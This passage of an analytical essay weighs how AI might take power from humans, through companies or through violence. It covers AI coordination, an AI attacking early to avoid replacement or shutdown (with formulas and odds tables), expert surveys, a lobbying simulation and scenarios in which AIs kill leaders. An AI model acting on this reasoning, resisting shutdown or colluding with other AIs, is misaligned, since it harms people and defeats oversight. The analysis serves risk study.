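Rival AIs could act as one side if they coordinated, which would help them on either route. AIs that run companies, for example, could fix prices or lobby together. A cartel can survive if one member leaves, and its members often face only a fine. But if one AI reported a planned rebellion, humans might shut down all the others involved. AIs would therefore need to trust each other much more to start a war than to run a cartel.

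### Who would keep the power on?

An AI that killed the people who run power stations would soon lose its electricity. Until robots can replace those people, an AI needs human workers, and the easiest way to get them is to pay them.

In *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, factories produce tens of thousands of humanoid robots a month by the end of 2029. Suppose an AI needed ten million robots to maintain its power grid, mines and chip factories. One factory building 30,000 a month would take almost 28 years to supply them, but a hundred would take just over three months. So a war might become practical fairly suddenly, once robots could build more robot factories.

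AI will probably be able to do most desk work before it can do most physical work. In a February 2026 survey, 59 people concerned with catastrophic risks estimated when there would be an even chance that AI could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Their median estimate was 2033. One respondent said the date would be one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone, because robots were the limiting factor. There may therefore be a period when AI can run a company but still needs human employees for physical work.

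A period with capable AI but no good robots would favor the corporate route. Good robots would also weaken humans' position on that route, because people whose work nobody needs have less leverage. But robots matter more to the military route, since an AI that defeated humans without them may be unable to survive afterward.

### An AI that expects to be replaced

*Can the AI afford to wait*, an essay from an online forum, argues that an AI may attack early if it expects its developers to retrain or replace it. The developers might even abandon it for reasons it couldn't control, such as the board firing the chief executive.

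The essay predicts that such an AI will weigh how fast its goals might change against how fast its chance of success is improving. Suppose it has a 20% chance of winning now, and the chance rises by ten percentage points a year. If it faces a 2% risk of replacement each year, it does best to wait eight years, until it is certain to win. With a 15% annual risk, it does best to attack after four years, when its chance is 60%. With a 40% annual risk, it does best to attack immediately, even though it will probably lose.

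Humans would have a better chance against an AI in such a hurry. The author suspects that the first AI able to attempt a takeover could still be well below human level at many mental tasks. One reader objected that an AI could do more than attack or wait, and that a fairly weak one would probably try nonviolent methods first. The author found this sensible. The objection doesn't fully answer the argument, because nonviolent methods can also be slow. But an AI that expected to last only a year might settle for a deal that benefited it within that year.

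*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) expresses a similar worry as a formula. Suppose an AI gets a reward of 1 each year that it runs, values each year's reward γ times as much as the previous year's, and faces a chance p of shutdown each year. The expected value of cooperating is 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). Seizing control removes the risk of shutdown but reduces the AI's total reward by C, so its expected value is γ/(1 − γ) − C.

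If γ is 0.99 and p is 1%, cooperating is worth about 50 and seizing control is worth 99 − C. The AI does better by attacking unless C, its losses from the attack, exceeds about 49 years of normal reward. Saklakov concludes that a capable, far-sighted AI would attack unless strong alignment or institutions prevented it.

That conclusion depends heavily on an assumption that every attack succeeds. Suppose instead that attacking costs nothing, but humans permanently shut down an AI that fails. With γ still at 0.99, the AI would need these odds before an attack made sense:

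| Chance of shutdown each year | Value of cooperating | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 | 92% |
| 1% | 50 | 51% |
| 10% | 9 | 9% |

An AI that saw little risk of being shut down or replaced would attack only if it was almost sure to win, while one that expected to be replaced within a decade or so might attack even with very little chance of winning. An AI could also lower its risk of shutdown lawfully by becoming indispensable to its employer, so early success on the corporate route could remove its reason to take the military one.

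The argument from replacement applies only to an AI that plans ahead. The gradual process that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require any AI to do so. A company that upgrades its purchasing AI gives the new version the same budget and permissions, so AI systems as a whole lose no influence.

### Surveys and forecasts

The most direct attempt to compare scenarios like these is more than six years old. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 responded. Respondents had to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning that humanity had died out or fallen permanently and drastically short of its potential. They then estimated how likely each of five scenarios, or "other", was to have been the cause.

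| Scenario | Closest route |
|---|---|
| One hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Military |
| Several AIs learn to seek influence, then fail catastrophically once they are capable enough | Could be either |
| AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people want, and humans permanently lose some influence | Corporate |
| Humans fight a war that AI helped to cause or worsen | Military |
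| Someone deliberately misuses AI | Could be either |

The researchers' median estimates for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and their median for "other" was 20%. They disagreed a lot despite the similar medians for the five scenarios. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more, and 96% of the researchers gave at least one scenario 10% or less. They also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

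Adding up the rows wouldn't give a reliable total for each route, because medians don't add up that way and, as Clarke and colleagues acknowledge, the scenarios overlap. In the survey, 69% of the researchers had lowered their estimate for the single hostile AI since entering the field. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of expert interviews, still found that takeover by an unaligned AI was the most common story of how AI could cause an existential disaster, though some interviewees put more weight on gradual disempowerment, extreme inequality or collapsing institutions.

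No survey or forecast from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked people to compare the corporate and military routes. The median estimate in the February 2026 survey was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, but a single question covered all causes together. Respondents also wanted much more work on humans using AI to seize power and slightly less on misaligned AI, though perhaps only because they thought the first problem was getting too little attention.

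Larger surveys don't show which route is likelier either. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. The question was open-ended, so nobody had to compare the two routes. Amadori and colleagues list individual estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, from 0% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to more than 95% for Yudkowsky, but each estimate combines all the ways AI might cause extinction.

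Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in an AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He complained that its questions about human extinction didn't specify a mechanism. Two people who answer 10% could have different futures in mind, so a policy that reassures one might alarm the other.

### A model in which lobbying defeats regulation

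One attempt to put numbers on the growth of corporate power is a simulation that its author submitted to an online forum. (The forum automatically rejected the post under a rule against AI-assisted writing, so it hasn't had the criticism that posts there usually get.) In the model, AI companies gain power as their technical lead, their market share and the value of the work they automate increase. Society responds in stages:

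- Public awareness rises with unemployment, after a delay of 1.5 years.
- Awareness leads to regulation after a further 2.5 years.
- Lobbying, which grows with the companies' power, weakens the regulation.

The strength of society's response is the strength of its policies multiplied by (1 − capture), where capture is the share of their effect that lobbying cancels. The companies reach 60% of power around 2031 in the fastest scenario and around 2041 in the slowest. At that point, society's response is below 8% of full strength in every scenario, and the author concludes that the best time to intervene ends around 2027.

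The estimate of AI's growth is based on measurements such as the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, which had doubled about every seven months. The estimate of political delay is based on earlier laws, including the six years between public pressure for American antitrust law and the Sherman Act. The estimate of how fast capture grows is based on lobbying budgets, including OpenAI's, which increased sevenfold between 2023 and 2024.

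That increase is a poor basis for a forecast because OpenAI started from almost nothing. Another sevenfold increase would have brought its spending to about $12 million in 2025, but it spent nearly $3 million. Spending also measures a company's effort rather than its success in cancelling parts of a law.

The response in the model is weak largely because of the assumption about capture, meaning how much of a policy's effect lobbying cancels. If policies are at 60% of full strength and lobbying cancels 90% of their effect, the response is 6%. If lobbying cancels half, the response is 30%. The author says the response could even turn negative, but the formula allows this only if lobbying cancels more than the whole effect of a law.

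The 2027 deadline may also follow mostly from the assumed delays, which add up to the four years between 2027 and the crisis in 2031. If the crisis came in 2041, the same delays would give a deadline of 2037.

The post acknowledges many of these problems. It calls capture the least empirically grounded part of the model, and notes that the model treats the AI companies as a fairly unified group and ignores energy shortages. It also says that growing corporate power could provoke more opposition, as seems to have happened in the 2026 midterms. The model might be useful for seeing which assumptions matter, but its dates aren't reliable.

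Even a perfect version of the model wouldn't settle which route is likelier, because it is about people who control AI companies, not AI that escapes their control. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* describes a more relevant model. In it, people become less able to tell whether AI is doing what they want, AI systems stop cooperating with oversight, and influence-seeking patterns can come to dominate. The paper draws on the same essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano from which Clarke and colleagues took two of their scenarios.

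### People who fight back

*Why do we need social singularity?*, an August 2026 paper by Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticizes gradual scenarios for leaving out much of what could slow them down. It focuses mainly on the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms build up until society collapses. In both, the harmful effects of AI reinforce one another and very little counteracts them.

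Jedlička argues that people react to what they believe AI will do, as well as to what it has done. A healthy bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. A widespread belief that AI is about to take over could instead prevent a takeover, because people might restrict AI first. Jedlička calls this a *social singularity*, a turning point at which the expectation of a technological breakthrough disrupts society enough to redirect or stop the technology.

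People whose income depends on AI might become "AI-loyalists", while those who had lost jobs or independence might organize against it. Children who grow up with AI companions might also become loyalists out of personal attachment. Reactions would also differ by country. The European Union might cope with job losses better than the United States because it has stronger social protections, so a single worldwide slide into disempowerment looks unlikely.

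The criticism is right that people will resist. Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI after their 2023 strike, and American voters rejected data centers in nearly all of the November 2026 ballot measures on them. But resistance can fail. The Luddites, one of Jedlička's main examples, broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the British government responded with soldiers and the death penalty. The farmworkers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s may have done better, since many farmers were slow to bring the machines back.

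Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to weaken as people lose economic leverage. Jedlička points out that today's displaced workers are often skilled professionals who may be better placed to organize. Organizing would help them win votes, even if strikes no longer worked.

Resistance could make the corporate route less likely and violence more likely. A fight between AI-loyalists and their opponents would start as a war among humans. If the loyalists relied on AI to win, AI might still end up with much of the power. Their opponents might shut down much of the AI if they won.

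Jedlička accepts that AI might attempt a takeover whatever the public does, and that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. The paper gives good reasons to distrust any forecast that follows a smooth curve, but it doesn't offer a predictive model or enough information to estimate how much less likely the corporate route is.

### Scenarios that contain both routes

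CFG's scenarios differ mainly in whether automated research makes AI advance quickly and in whether one actor or several control the most advanced AI. There are five scenarios with two endings each. These three endings show how differently power could shift:

| Ending | What happens | Who has power at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon blackmail | American AI companies pressure Europe by threatening to leave | A few companies with human owners |
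| Hot war | China invades Taiwan, and automated forces on both sides retaliate within seconds | Unclear, with nuclear war possible |
| Loss of control | AI systems that already run most organizations kill or coerce human leaders | AI |

In "Silicon blackmail", AI handles much of the companies' work, including legal reviews and product strategy. When the European Commission refuses to weaken its rules, the companies start suspending their services, and Europe struggles to keep essential digital systems running. The companies have enormous power, but people still own them and receive the profits.

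"Hot war" starts with a dispute between governments whose commanders have automated so much that people can't keep up with the fighting. After Chinese strikes on American data centers, the United States warns that it will treat further strikes as a nuclear first strike. AI makes the war faster and harder to stop, but doesn't pursue power of its own.

In "Loss of control", AI takes power by both routes. By 2030, AI systems run entire organizations while the people nominally in charge approve their recommendations. In 2032, small drones kill dozens of political and business leaders within 24 hours, and their replacements all want to build robots faster. The AIs have different goals but have avoided fighting each other because they might all be destroyed. They agree to build a single successor whose goals are a compromise among theirs.

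Some of the AIs care about humans, so the successor sets aside an area about the size of North America for people, who live there comfortably but can't leave. This scenario combines fast progress, many rivals, good coordination and capable robots. Having many rivals prevents a war among the AIs but can't protect humans once the AIs find a way to cooperate.

CFG doesn't assign probabilities to the endings, and we can't infer them by counting endings, because CFG chose the scenarios partly to provoke thought. In one scenario, AI progress has largely stalled by late 2026, which already looks wrong. The scenarios are most useful for testing policies. For example, building its own AI systems could prepare Europe for "Silicon blackmail", but it would do little to stop a coordinated attack by the AIs themselves.

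### Why a detailed story can seem too likely

In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in US-Soviet relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

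If a story about AI gaining power has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones have, the whole story has only about a 26% chance. Adding a convincing detail about how an AI bribes a senator or releases a virus makes that particular story less likely, though the story may feel more plausible.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed the investment, chips and politics that AI development depends on. They argue that dramatic plots attract attention and that numerical estimates make speculation look objective. Their search ended in September 2024, so it missed a later account by Kulveit and colleagues that covers economics and politics in much more detail. But their warning about numbers still applies to the forum model, whose precise dates rest partly on guesses.

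A route can be likely even if every detailed story about it is unlikely. If there were 50 mutually exclusive ways for AI to gain power through companies, each with a 0.5% chance, the total would be 25%. That may be one reason "other" had the highest median in the survey by Clarke and colleagues.

Both routes can also happen together, as they did for the East India Company. Suppose there is a 30% chance that humans lose power at least partly through companies and a 20% chance that they lose it at least partly through violence, including a 10% chance of both. The total risk is then 40%, because the 10% is counted only once. People who agree on all these chances can still disagree about whether one route is likelier, depending on how they classify the mixed cases. Counting them as corporate makes the corporate route three times as likely as the military one (30% to 10%), while counting them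 as military makes the two routes equally likely (20% each).
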